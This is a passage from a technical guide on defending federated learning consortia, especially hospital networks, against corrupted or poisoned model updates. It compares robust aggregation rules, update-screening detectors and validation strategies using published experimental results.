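With one bad site, $\delta$ is 0.2 in a consortium of five and 0.02 in a consortium of fifty, so the bound is ten times as high for the smaller group at the same heterogeneity. A group of five can rarely grow to fifty, but it can lower $\zeta$ by agreeing on units, scan protocols and preprocessing before training starts.

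The exception is when one model can fit every honest site's data perfectly. The honest gradients then all approach zero towards the end of training, and a corrupted update stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large neural networks usually have enough capacity to fit the data this well. No model can do so if the sites' data contradict each other, for example when two hospitals outline the same kind of tumour by different conventions.

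They also proposed bucketing, which loses less of the information from honest sites. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups, and applies a robust rule to these averages, which differ less than single updates do. With buckets of two and no attacker, the median's accuracy in the experiment above rose from 80% to 96%. But one bad update corrupts the average of its whole bucket. If one of five sites is malicious, only one of the three buckets is bad and the median still works. With four sites there are only two buckets, and the median of two values is their average, so the bad bucket can still distort the result. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) lists this spread of bad updates as a drawback of mixing steps in general, along with extra computation.

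They also recommend centred clipping, which caps each update's distance from an estimate of the average, such as the previous round's result. It matched plain averaging in the test without attackers and reached 92% under the mimic attack. Its proof covers at most 10% bad participants, so a consortium needs at least ten members for the guarantee to hold when one is bad.

### A median in four hospitals

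*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test for a small consortium. Its model turns an MRI scan of the brain into a synthetic CT scan, which radiotherapy planners can use to calculate doses without exposing the patient to a real CT. The data came from 102 patients at five centres with different scanners. Centres A, B, C and D, with 15, 14, 21 and 29 patients, trained the model for 20 rounds. Centre E, with 23 patients, only tested it.

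The researchers corrupted one training centre at a time by blending random noise into its MRI and CT images at 10%, 50% or 100%, where 100% left only noise. They trained with federated averaging and again with the coordinate-wise median, using FedProx's penalty on local drift both times. They left out Krum because four participants are too few for it.

Errors are in Hounsfield units (HU), the scale of CT brightness on which air is −1000 and water is 0. The next table shows the average error when centre D's images were pure noise, the worst case overall.

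| Tested at | Averaging, no attack | Averaging, D corrupted | Median, no attack | Median, D corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre A | 87 | 765 | 89 | 85 |
| Centre B | 119 | 790 | 109 | 123 |
| Centre C | 95 | 740 | 98 | 127 |
| Centre E (external) | 107 | 787 | 109 | 131 |

With averaging, one hospital's bad data made the model useless everywhere, including at a hospital that had taken no part in training. Taking the median instead brought the error back to normal at centre A and close to normal at centre B, but left about 30 HU of extra error at centre C and more than 20 HU at centre E. One possible reason is that the median of four values averages the middle two, and one of those can come from the corrupted site.

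The results at centre E show how the damage depended on which hospital was corrupted.

| Corrupted centre | Averaging: 10%, 50%, 100% noise | Median: 10%, 50%, 100% noise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 111, 122, 192 | 111, 116, 115 |
| B | 104, 117, 223 | 108, 115, 111 |
| C | 119, 180, 624 | 109, 119, 124 |
| D | 121, 207, 787 | 109, 114, 131 |

Centres C and D did the most harm, which Raggio and colleagues attribute to the two centres' larger share of the data. Centre D had 37% of the training centres' patients.

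The median gave a lower error than averaging in every comparison at 50% and 100% noise, and in 11 of 16 at 10% noise. Averaging was better in the other five, all of which had one of the two small centres corrupted, where 10% noise did little harm. Raggio and colleagues suggest that such light noise may be impossible to distinguish from ordinary differences between scanners. When one of the larger centres, C or D, had 10% noise, averaging's error at centre B rose by 13 to 16 HU, and the median removed most of that increase. Many of the other differences at this noise level are only a few HU, well within the spread of the results.

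Without an attack, using the median raised the error by at most 5 HU at any centre and lowered it by 10 HU at centre B, a small loss of accuracy compared with the digit experiments. However, noisy images are a crude form of corruption, and nobody in this experiment designed updates to get past the median. Raggio and colleagues warn that routine quality checks look for plausible anatomy. A synthetic scan with correct anatomy but slightly wrong brightness could pass those checks and distort the radiation dose.

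### The dispute over clipping

Clipping takes the least computation of these rules, but researchers disagree about whether it stops backdoors. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. One attacker per round tried to make the model read certain people's sevens as ones. Clipping updates to a maximum size of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. A maximum of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to the combined update helped.

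*Attack of the Tails* (2020) came to the opposite conclusion, because attackers who tuned their updates to the cap could get past every defence in its tests. Krum even strengthened the attack, because it sometimes rejected honest updates and accepted the one with the backdoor.

The two studies differ in what data the honest participants had. In Sun and colleagues' study, they had correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits, so their training worked against the backdoor. *Attack of the Tails* used rare inputs that only the attacker had. A capped push in every round adds up to a large offset when little honest training opposes it, as the formula for a small push in every round shows. Clipping therefore works against backdoors on common inputs but fails on rare ones if the attacker keeps pushing over many rounds.

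A cap also protects a small consortium less than it protected the participants in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. There, an attacker with a weight of 1/30 could push the model by 0.1 per round under a cap of 3. A cap of 5 allowed a push of 0.17, which was enough to plant the backdoor. With five equal sites, a cap of 3 allows a push of 0.6, and the cap would have to drop to 0.5 to limit the push to 0.1. In the experiment, 90% of honest updates were below 2 in most rounds, so a cap of 0.5 would probably shrink many honest updates too.

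### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that covers every attack within stated limits, including attacks that no one has tried in an experiment. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presented the first general certificate for backdoors in federated learning.

1. In each round, the server averages the updates, caps the size of the whole resulting model, and adds random noise to its parameters before sending it out.
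2. After the last round, the server makes 1,000 copies of the model with different noise. For each new case, the copies vote and the most common answer becomes the prediction.
3. From the margin of the vote, the server calculates a radius for that case. If the margin is too small, it gives no prediction.

The radius limits how much the attacker may have altered each poisoned record, for example how strong a patch on an image may be. For any backdoor below the radius, a model trained on clean data would have given the same answer. With a single attacker, the radius depends on the following quantities:

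$$\text{radius} \;\propto\; \frac{\sigma}{p\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta\,r}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise in the round of the attack, $p$ is the attacker's weight, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the attacker scales up the update. The attacker takes $\tau$ local training steps of size $\eta$, and $r$ is the poisoned share of each batch. All else equal, the radius is a quarter as large for an attacker with 20% of the weight as for one with 5%. The server cannot observe $\gamma$ or $r$, so a consortium must assume values for them, and the certificate is only as reliable as those assumptions.

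The guarantee is only that the certified answer matches the clean model's, so it is wrong whenever the clean model would have been. It assumes that the attack happens in a single round, with honest training afterwards, though Xie and colleagues say that the analysis can extend to repeated attacks. The proof also requires a convex error function, one with a single valley. Logistic regression, which Xie and colleagues tested on loan records and handwritten characters, meets this requirement, so a bank with a simple credit model could use such a certificate. A radiology consortium currently cannot, because deep networks for medical images do not have convex error functions.

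### How the rules rank

In most papers, researchers test a new rule against a few attacks they chose themselves. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran 15 attacks against 17 defences under the same conditions, on handwritten digits and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows their averages for the photographs. The middle column gives overall accuracy under attacks meant to cause general damage, and the right-hand column shows how often targeted attacks, mostly backdoors, produced the attacker's answer.

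| Rule | Accuracy under general attacks | Success of targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 57% | 58% |
| Norm clipping | 65% | 55% |
| Centred clipping | 62% | 60% |
| Trimmed mean | 62% | 62% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 69% | 55% |
| Geometric median | 67% | 52% |
| Krum | 60% | 9% |
| Multi-Krum | 65% | 9% |
| Bulyan | 63% | 11% |
| CRFL | 51% | 63% |

The median was the best of these rules against general damage but barely better than averaging against backdoors. Krum and its relatives showed the opposite pattern. A backdoor changes many parameters slightly, which may be why rules that compare whole updates work better against it than rules that treat each parameter separately. On the digits, however, the median reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 77% to 42%. CRFL did worse than plain averaging in both columns, but it was tested on a deep network, which its proof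 does not cover.

Two other defences, DnC and FLAME, kept accuracy near 70% and held the success rate of targeted attacks to 18%. DnC drops the updates that stand out most along the direction in which all the updates vary most. FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise. FLTrust had the highest accuracy, 72%, but targeted attacks succeeded 46% of the time, and it needs a small trusted dataset on the server.

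Most of these figures were lower when participants' data differed. With several local training passes per round, as in most consortia, differing data reduced Krum's accuracy under general attacks on the photographs from 74% to 58%. The median rule's accuracy stayed at about 71%, and Multi-Krum's fell only from 74% to 72%. On the digits, the median rule's accuracy fell from 86% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when data differ between participants.

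Their simulations had 20 or more participants and several attackers, so the exact ranking may not hold for five hospitals with one bad member. The averages also hide the effect of tailored attacks, such as the ones in *Attack of the Tails* that Krum made more effective.

In a newer comparison, *Dynamic Trust-Aware Federated Aggregation for Privacy-Aware Multicentric Healthcare AI* (2026), Badidi and Elharrouss found similar results for the median. They simulated 100 sites, some of which reversed their updates and multiplied them by five. With 30% of sites attacking, a simple image classifier's accuracy fell from 39% to 5% under averaging and to 30% under the median. Their own rule, which also weights sites by their record in earlier rounds, kept accuracy at 33%. On a text task without attackers, the median scored 24%, against 27% for averaging. The median took the server 1.6 times as long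 as averaging, but the extra time is negligible next to the hours hospitals spend on training.

### Matching the rule to the consortium

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all require the server to have access to each site's update. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates, and many consortia want it because, as Raggio and colleagues also showed, individual updates can reveal which patients a hospital trained on. Each site can still clip its own update before encrypting it, although a dishonest site could skip that step. The server can also clip the combined model's parameters and add noise to them, as in CRFL.

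If the server does see individual updates, a pilot without any attack shows how much a robust rule would reduce the model's performance. The consortium trains once with averaging and once with the rule, then compares the results at every site and for every rare category, because the overall score can hide poor results at a site whose updates the rule excludes. The table assumes that at most one participant is bad and that all sites have equal weight.

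| Participants | Data across sites | Individual updates visible | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any | yes | Clipping. No rule can tell which of two sites is wrong. |
| 3 or 4 | similar | yes | Median |
| 3 or 4 | very different | yes | Median if the pilot shows little loss at every site, otherwise clipping |
| 5 or more | similar | yes | Median against general damage, Multi-Krum if backdoors are the main worry. Bulyan is an option from 7. |
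| 5 to 9 | very different | yes | Buckets of two, then the geometric median |
| 10 or more | very different | yes | Centred clipping, or buckets of two with the geometric median |
| any | any | no | Clipping at each site, with a cap and noise on the combined model |

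## Screening updates before they are combined

Update screening compares each update with other updates and flags unusual ones so that someone can ask the site about them. A robust rule, such as the median, limits a corrupted update's effect on the shared model but does not reveal that a site has a problem. If a hospital's software starts exporting glucose in the wrong unit, the median may limit the effect on the shared model for months while the hospital keeps training on bad records. Like the median, screening requires access to individual updates.

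A consortium that wants to screen updates has to make four decisions, in this order:

1. what to measure in each update
2. which values count as normal (the baseline)
3. how far from normal an update must be to raise an alarm (the threshold)
4. what happens after an alarm

### What to measure

The simplest measure is an update's length, the same norm $\|\Delta_i\|$ that norm clipping caps. Dividing it by the median length in that round shows how many times longer than usual the update is:

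$$\ell_i = \frac{\|\Delta_i\|}{\text{median}_j\,\|\Delta_j\|}$$

An update's length is most useful for detecting enlarged updates, such as the fivefold enlargement that model replacement needs among five equal sites. It also helps detect some mistakes, such as a site running fifty local passes over its data instead of five.

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length. The server picks a reference $r$, often the average of the other sites' updates, and calculates

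$$\cos(\Delta_i, r) = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot r}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|r\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two updates point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It is best at detecting reversed updates, which a site might send if it has swapped the codes for "healthy" and "ill".

Suppose a model has two parameters and the other sites' updates average (0.10, 0.02).

| Update under test | Values | Length | Cosine with the average |
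|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest site | (0.12, 0.01) | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Update multiplied by ten | (1.00, 0.20) | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Reversed update | (−0.10, −0.02) | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| Small corrupted change | (0.10, 0.04) | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Honest hospital with unusual patients | (0.02, 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.38 |

Screening updates by length catches only the multiplied update. Screening by cosine similarity catches the reversed one, but it also makes the hospital with unusual patients look far more suspicious than the site that sent a small corrupted change.

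A third measure is distance after dimension reduction. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the round's updates differ most, and the server keeps only each update's position along the first two. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $V_2$, the distance between two sites is

$$d_{ij} = \|V_2^\top(\Delta_i - \Delta_j)\|$$

Looking for clusters among the updates works best for finding a fault that several sites share. If three hospitals install the same faulty preprocessing script, their updates may form a cluster away from the rest.

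The server can also compare a site with its own past. Let $m_i^t$ be any figure for site $i$ in round $t$, such as the model's error on local data, and let $\bar m_i$ and $s_i$ be its mean and standard deviation over earlier rounds:

$$h_i^t = \frac{m_i^t - \bar m_i}{s_i}$$

A large value points to something that started suddenly, such as a software upgrade, a new scanner or an intruder. A fault present since the first round does not produce one. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes a detector of this kind, which raises an alarm when a site's training error stalls or jumps.

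All these measures can miss a change confined to a few parameters. Suppose an honest update changes each of ten million parameters by about 0.001, which gives it a length of about 3.16. A corrupted update makes the same changes and also moves 1,000 of the parameters by a further 0.01, ten times the usual amount. Its length is only about 0.5% greater, and its cosine similarity with the honest update is above 0.99.

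Mi, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection*, therefore split each update into fragments, such as the individual image filters in one layer of the model. They score each fragment by its Mahalanobis distance:

$$d_{ij} = \sqrt{(M_{ij} - \bar M)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (M_{ij} - \bar M)}$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is fragment $j$ of site $i$'s update, $\bar M$ is the average fragment, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how fragments normally vary. Deviations count more in directions where fragments rarely differ. The server then removes the sites with the most outlying fragments. However, the operator must choose in advance how many sites to remove, so the method removes honest sites when no update is corrupted. *Privacy-Preserving and Poisoning-Robust Federated Learning for Industrial IoT* (2026) proposes a similar refinement,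 calculating cosine similarity separately for several layers.

### Why a few sites make a poor baseline

Many detectors express a measurement as a number of standard deviations from the baseline's mean. If measurements of honest updates follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 2.58 standard deviations falsely flags 1% of them, but this calculation is inaccurate in a small consortium.

The five updates in the earlier example, −1.00, 0.08, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12, have a mean of −0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.49, so the corrupted update is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. If the site had sent −1,000,000 instead, the distance would still be 1.79 standard deviations, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation too. Among $n$ sites, no value can be more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the mean. With eight sites or fewer, a threshold of 2.58 standard deviations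 can therefore never flag an update.

Leaving out the site under test avoids this. The other four updates have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.016, which puts −1.00 about 67 standard deviations away. But four values give only a rough estimate of how much honest sites vary. If honest values follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anything from 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. An honest site then crosses the 2.58 threshold about 10% of the time instead of 1%. With 19 other sites to compare against, that rate falls to about 2%.

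Collecting values over many rounds gives a larger sample, but a hundred rounds from five hospitals still describe only five hospitals.

### GShield: a baseline from early rounds

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GSHIELD*, take their baseline from the first rounds of training, which they assume to be free of attacks.

1. In each early round, the server takes the part of every update that belongs to the model's last layer and compares these parts by cosine similarity.
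2. It splits the sites into two clusters and combines only the updates in the larger, denser one.
3. It records the mean and standard deviation of the similarities in that cluster, and averages them over the early rounds to get $\mu$ and $\sigma$.
4. In later rounds, it accepts an update only if its similarity score is close enough to the baseline: $|\text{sim}_i - \mu|/\sigma \leq z$, where $z$ is the threshold.

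The test had 50 participants, half of whom took part in each round. Between 5% and 25% of participants were malicious and relabelled one class of records as another. Sameera and colleagues divided the data using a Dirichlet distribution, a common way to simulate heterogeneity, with a parameter of 0.5. Lower values make the division more uneven, and 0.5 already leaves many participants with few examples of some classes.

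On one set of network-traffic records, with 25% malicious participants and five early rounds, the model still recognised 77% of cases in the attacked class with GShield, compared with less than 1% with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or FLAME. GShield's advantage was much smaller on pictures of clothing with 5% malicious participants, where it reached 96% and the other methods 93% to 96%.

These figures describe the finished model. Sameera and colleagues did not report how many honest updates GShield rejected, and they did not test it with only one bad participant. Because the server splits the sites into two clusters, it rejects some honest updates in every early round, even though nobody is attacking. The rejected updates are likely to come from unusual sites, so the baseline describes normal variation too narrowly. If a hospital has used the wrong unit since the first round, the assumption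 that early rounds are clean is false.

### EnCAgg: a baseline from trusted sites

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, assume instead that the server knows a few sites to be honest.

1. The server reduces each update to its position along the two directions in which the updates differ most.
2. It measures the distances between the trusted sites and uses one of the shorter ones as a radius.
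3. It forms clusters around updates that have at least five neighbours within that radius. Isolated updates stay outside the clusters.
4. It keeps the cluster that contains the trusted sites or is closest to them, except for members too far from every trusted site. It drops the other clusters and sets the isolated updates aside.
5. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the cluster it kept. The server repeats the clustering, and an isolated honest update can now join the cluster if an artificial point bridges the gap.
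6. The server drops everything still outside the cluster and gives the remaining real updates equal weight.

The tests used 20 participants for image tasks and 50 for news recommendation, mostly with 10% or 60% malicious. The settings do not include the degree of heterogeneity, and no test had only one bad participant. When two of the 20 participants used an attack designed to be hard to detect on the CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy with plain averaging fell to 37%, from 82% without an attack, while accuracy with EnCAgg was 81%. EnCAgg also reached 81% when 60% of participants were malicious, because the trusted sites, rather than the majority, decide which cluster is normal.

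A hospital consortium would struggle to decide which sites to trust, because a contract and a good reputation are evidence of a hospital's intentions but not of whether its preprocessing script works. The clustering would also need different settings, since four honest hospitals are too few to form a cluster that requires five neighbours. No settings would catch every attack, because attackers can craft updates that stay within a detector's tolerance.

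The second round of clustering is meant to recover honest outliers. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed the artificial points, scores on the news task dropped by only about 0.1 points, but an average over 50 participants could easily hide a much larger loss for one unusual site.

### Hospitals that check one another

Kuo and Pham (2021), in *Detecting model misconducts in decentralized healthcare federated learning*, built a detector for consortia without a central server. The sites publish their models on a shared blockchain ledger, and each site runs three tests on what the others publish:

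- Is the new model a copy of an earlier one, or does it contain empty components?
- Has the site's model suddenly changed direction compared with previous rounds?
- Does the model perform very differently on the checking site's own patients than the same site's earlier models did?

One positive test is enough to raise an alarm. The first test also detects a site that resends an old model by mistake because of a network delay.

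Kuo and Pham simulated four sites that trained simple models to predict heart attacks, cancer and a bowel infection. They divided the patients among the sites at random, so the sites' data did not differ by design. In every round, each site's models had a 25% chance of being tampered with, so the study did not test the case of a single bad site.

The detector caught 87% to 100% of the tampering. But when it had to identify both the site and the round, only 20% to 30% of its alarms were correct. A quarter of all models were corrupted, so 25% of its alarms would have been correct if it had flagged every model. For a mixture of all ten kinds of tampering, the detector flagged roughly 75% to 89% of honest models, judging from the published figures.

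On the infection data, every site the detector flagged had published corrupted models at some point, though not necessarily in the round when it was flagged. This is weak evidence of the detector's accuracy, because practically every site published some corrupted models over the 885 rounds, so almost any site it flagged would have counted as correct.

As tested, the full detector cannot find one corrupted update among many honest ones. Its check for copied or empty models is still worth adopting, because it takes little compute and honest training practically never produces either.

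### Tests with one bad participant

*Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests a screening method on heartbeat recordings with three participants, one of them malicious. The server trains a reference model on a trusted public dataset and records the activity in one of its last layers. A second model learns from these records what normal activity looks like. The server then loads each participant's parameters into the reference model, runs it on public test cases, and calculates the percentage of cases in which the activity looks abnormal.

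The researchers based the threshold on the reference model, whose activity looked abnormal in 15% of test cases. That rate differed by 10 percentage points from the rate on its training cases, so they set the threshold at 15 + 10 = 25%.

| Fault at site 3 | Honest site 1 | Honest site 2 | Corrupted site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 14.5% | 19.0% | 100% |
| Labels of two classes swapped | 12.1% | 21.3% | 47.7% |
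| Noisy recordings | 13.3% | 22.1% | 100% |
| Reversed parameters | 10.0% | 11.7% | 100% |

The detector caught the bad site every time and raised no false alarms. But one honest site came within three percentage points of the threshold, although its data differed only in having about half as many recordings of one type of heartbeat. A hospital with no such recordings might have crossed it. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold lets small amounts of poisoning through, and that the method does not suit tasks such as recognising rare diseases, for which a stable public dataset may not exist.

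Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting*, obtained a much worse result with one bad site in ten. Their detector combined six measures, including each update's length, its cosine similarity and an estimate of how much it improves the model. The bad site reversed its updates, and the data were very uneven (Dirichlet parameter 0.1). The detector missed the bad site in all three runs. Reversing an update leaves its length unchanged, and when honest hospitals' updates already point in different directions, a reversed one does not stand out. The bad site did no measurable harm to the model's accuracy in this experiment.

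Enlarged updates were easier to catch, but not always. The paper rates detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of bad sites caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. When four of ten sites multiplied their updates by 30, the score was between 0.98 and 1.00. In a separate experiment on very uneven data, three of ten sites multiplied theirs by 100, and the score was only 0.64.

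### Twenty false alarms for three true ones

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when corrupted updates are rare. Twenty sites send 2,000 updates over 100 rounds. Suppose five of these are corrupted, and the detector catches 60% of corrupted updates and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The expected numbers of alarms are

$$0.60 \times 5 = 3 \text{ true}, \qquad 0.01 \times 1{,}995 \approx 20 \text{ false}$$

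Only 3 of the 23 alarms (13%) are correct, and two corrupted updates get through. Catching all five corrupted updates would raise the share of correct alarms only to 20%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help more, because it would reduce the number of false alarms from 20 to two. But that requires a stricter threshold, which usually lets more corrupted updates through.

A false-alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors on 100 to 400 participants with moderately uneven data and no attacker. FLAME and FLDetector, which predicts each participant's model from its earlier ones, wrongly flagged 32% to 48% of participants. At a rate of 40%, the consortium of twenty would get about 800 false alarms.

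The paper's own detector, SafeFL, compares how well each participant's model handles a small synthetic dataset. The version that clusters these results wrongly flagged at most 2% of honest participants. Another version flags every participant with an above-median error, which should be about half of them, yet the paper reports that it wrongly flagged only 1% to 8% of honest participants. This contradiction is a reason to treat the whole comparison with caution.

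Repeated alarms from one site are better evidence of poisoning than a single alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the expected number of times an honest site is flagged in two consecutive rounds is only about 0.2 across all twenty sites and 100 rounds. If the five corrupted updates come from one site in consecutive rounds, the chance of at least two alarms in a row is 74%. Both figures assume that errors in different rounds are independent, but a hospital with unusual patients has the same patients in every round and may set off the alarm each time.

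### Honest hospitals that look corrupted

*Curse or Redemption?* (Zawad, Ali and colleagues, 2021) explains why heterogeneity undermines detectors based on cosine similarity in particular. These detectors look for models that have overfitted to a narrow set of features, as happens when a participant trains in a backdoor. An honest participant with a narrow range of data also overfits to its own features, so its update can look much the same. A children's hospital in a consortium of general hospitals could easily trigger a false alarm.

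Comparing a hospital's updates with its own earlier ones would help avoid rejecting a hospital whose data is correctly labelled but unusual in the same way every round. However, the same comparison would also accept updates from a hospital that has mislabelled its scans since the first round. The only way to distinguish the two cases is to check the hospital's records.

Wrongly excluding an honest site can distort the average as much as wrongly accepting a corrupted one. In the two-parameter example, suppose the unusual hospital is one of five equal sites. Excluding its update of (0.02, 0.10) lowers the average for the second parameter from 0.036 to 0.02. If the exclusion continues, the model learns nothing from that hospital's patients, which also harms other members that later see similar cases.

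### What an alarm should trigger

Some detectors exclude a site for good. Korobeinikov, Chuprov and Reznik (2024), in *Towards More Robust Federated Learning with Medical Imaging Model Anomaly Detection*, give each site a reputation $R$, which rises when its updates are close to the main cluster and falls when they are not. They combine it with the current update's closeness to the cluster, $d$, where both run from 0 to 1:

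$$\text{Trust} = \sqrt{R^2 + d^2} - \sqrt{(1-R)^2 + (1-d)^2}$$

The server then takes a weighted average of this value (85%) and the previous round's trust (15%). If the result falls below a threshold, the server excludes the site from all remaining rounds.

A good record does little to protect a site's trust under this formula. Suppose a site with a trust of 1 and a reputation of 0.9 sends an update with a closeness of 0.2. The formula gives 0.12, and after averaging, the site's trust falls to 0.25.

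The detector found both bad participants in every simulation, but the test was easy. Two of the ten participants had reversed all their chest X-ray labels. The other eight were honest and had similar data, so the experiment could not measure the harm of permanently excluding an honest participant with unusual data.

Permanently excluding a site after one alarm could remove most honest sites at ordinary error rates. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest site has a 63% chance of at least one in 100 rounds, so a consortium of twenty would lose about twelve honest members. Dou and colleagues ignore a suspicious update only for the current round, partly to avoid losing honest participants and partly because attackers may behave well in some rounds. The detector in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* excludes no one. It keeps a record of recent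 alarms for a while and lets a site regain trust by behaving steadily.

A consortium can also call the site that sent an update, which isn't possible when the participants are phones. After a first alarm, the coordinator can leave the update out for one round, or clip it, and ask the site to check its units, diagnosis codes, software version and record count. If alarms continue, someone at the site should compare a sample of training records with the originals. Removing a member should require evidence from such a check, not just a screening score.

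If the check finds nothing wrong, the coordinator should put the site's updates back into the average and from then on compare new updates with the site's own earlier ones. Otherwise the same patients will set off the same alarm in the next round, and staff will soon start to ignore it.

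## Testing the shared model on held-out data

Besides screening individual updates, a consortium can test the new shared model after a round by running it on a validation set (labelled cases kept out of training) and counting the errors. This needs only the combined model, so it works even when the server cannot see individual updates.

### Three places to keep the test cases

| Who holds the cases | What the test can reveal | What it can miss |
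|---|---|---|
| The coordinating server | A fall in accuracy from one round to the next, measured on the same cases | Errors on kinds of patients that the set lacks |
| Each site, which reports its score | Poor performance at one particular site | False scores, and labels that are wrong in the same way as the site's training data |
| An outside site that never trains | Damage that would reach new users of the model | Which member caused the damage |

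No participant can alter the result of a test run centrally on held-out data. But the central test set is likely to be small, or to come mostly from the coordinator's own hospital, because the consortium's members could not pool their records. If the set contains no children, the test cannot detect that the model has become worse for children.

Held-out sets kept at each site cover every site's patients, but the server has to accept the scores that sites report, just as it has to accept their record counts. An attacker can report any score that looks normal. An attacker who has planted a backdoor may not even need to lie, because the model's accuracy on ordinary cases stays the same.

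A hospital's validation score can also be misleading when the hospital reports it honestly. Suppose a hospital has swapped the codes for two diagnoses that together make up 30% of its patients, and then splits its records into training and validation cases. A perfect model would score 70% on the validation cases, while an otherwise perfect model that had learned the swap would score 100%. The hospital's score therefore rises as the shared model learns its mistake.

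An outside site avoids this problem because it has its own labels. In the brain-scan experiment by Raggio and colleagues, one hospital's noisy images clearly raised the error at the centre that took no part in training, but that result alone would not have been enough to identify the hospital.

Bujotzek and colleagues left out each of three German hospitals in turn, training a model on the other two hospitals' data and testing it on the one left out. Doing this for every member of a consortium takes one training run per member, but it also produces a model without each member's data that can be compared with the full model. If leaving out a site improves the model, that site's records are worth checking. The records may still be correct, since Bujotzek and colleagues also found that adding honest sites can make a model worse when their data differ.

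### Bad data that only the scores exposed

The best-documented faulty site belonged to a federation that used all three arrangements. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes the federation, which trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Each training site kept back 20% of its cases for validation. Six further sites, with 590 patients, took no part in training, and 332 of their cases went into a central test set.

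The team measured accuracy with the Dice score, which compares the model's outline with an expert's on a scale from 0 to 1. For the part of the tumour that takes up contrast dye, the final model scored 27% higher than the starting model on the training sites' validation cases, but only 15% higher at the outside sites. Scores from the training sites may therefore overstate how well a model will do at a hospital that joins later.

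During training, the team inspected the validation scores by hand. When wrong tumour outlines from some sites lowered the global score, the team could find and correct them while training continued. It found subtler errors only after training had ended, when it looked for sites with unusually low local scores. One was Site 48, which had contributed 46 cases with faulty outlines.

Site 48's scores had already differed clearly from the federation's average during training, before anyone acted on the difference. Pati and colleagues recommend automatic alerts for low scores, run on each site's own computers to limit how much information about its data leaks out.

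Site 48's validation set held only about nine cases, and their outlines may have contained the same errors as the training data. If so, a model that was right about the site's patients would still score badly. Pati and colleagues suggest that such errors could explain why the site's scores were so unstable.

Pati and colleagues saw no harm to the global model, whose average score kept rising, and they attribute this to the small size of Site 48, which had about 0.8% of the cases at the training sites. But one site can hold a model back slightly while 50 sites improve it, and they acknowledge not knowing how much better the model would have been without the faulty data. They also cite an earlier study in which neuroradiologists compared outlines for 100 cases without knowing who had drawn them. On average, the neuroradiologists rated a model's outlines above those drawn by experts, so a model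 may learn to disregard some errors in its training labels.

Site 48's small share of the weight probably also made it easier to find. Its updates had too little influence to make the shared model reproduce the site's labeling errors, so the model's predictions kept differing from the site's labels. With 20% of the weight, the same site might have pulled the model towards its errors and reported a respectable score.

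Bujotzek and colleagues report a similar experience in the German radiology network, where some bad data showed up only as poor performance at particular sites. They call these data malicious, but they describe invalid samples and no attack. The samples had passed the network's automatic checks, which covered properties such as image dimensions, orientation and the number of labels, so staff had to inspect the data by hand to find them.

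Bujotzek and colleagues ran one useful check without a model, counting the separate patches in each site's outlines of diseased lung tissue. Outlines from the three hospitals that had corrected a computer's draft contained more patches than those from the three that had drawn them by hand. A consortium can run such a count before the first training round.

### How a rare error disappears in the average

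Site 48 stood out because its score covered only its own cases. An average over all cases can hide a serious error in a small group of patients.

Suppose a model is about 90% accurate on 1,000 test cases, and 10 of these belong to a rare tumour subtype. A corrupted update then lowers detection of the subtype from 90% to 50%. The model finds five of the ten tumours instead of nine, so overall accuracy falls by 4 cases in 1,000, or 0.4 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the accuracy figure varies by chance from one test set to another, is

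$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.0095,$$

or 0.95 points. The fall is less than half of that, so the overall figure gives no reason for alarm. The test set would need 22,500 cases to bring the standard error down to 0.2 points, half the size of the fall.

Testing the old and new models on the same cases removes some of the noise, because most answers stay the same. But an ordinary round of training also changes some answers. If 30 other answers flip at random between right and wrong, the number of correct answers typically shifts by five or six, which is more than the four newly missed tumours.

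A test on the ten cases alone is much more sensitive. If the model still detected 90% of these tumours, the probability of finding five or fewer would be

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{10}{k}\,0.9^{k}\,0.1^{10-k} \approx 0.002.$$

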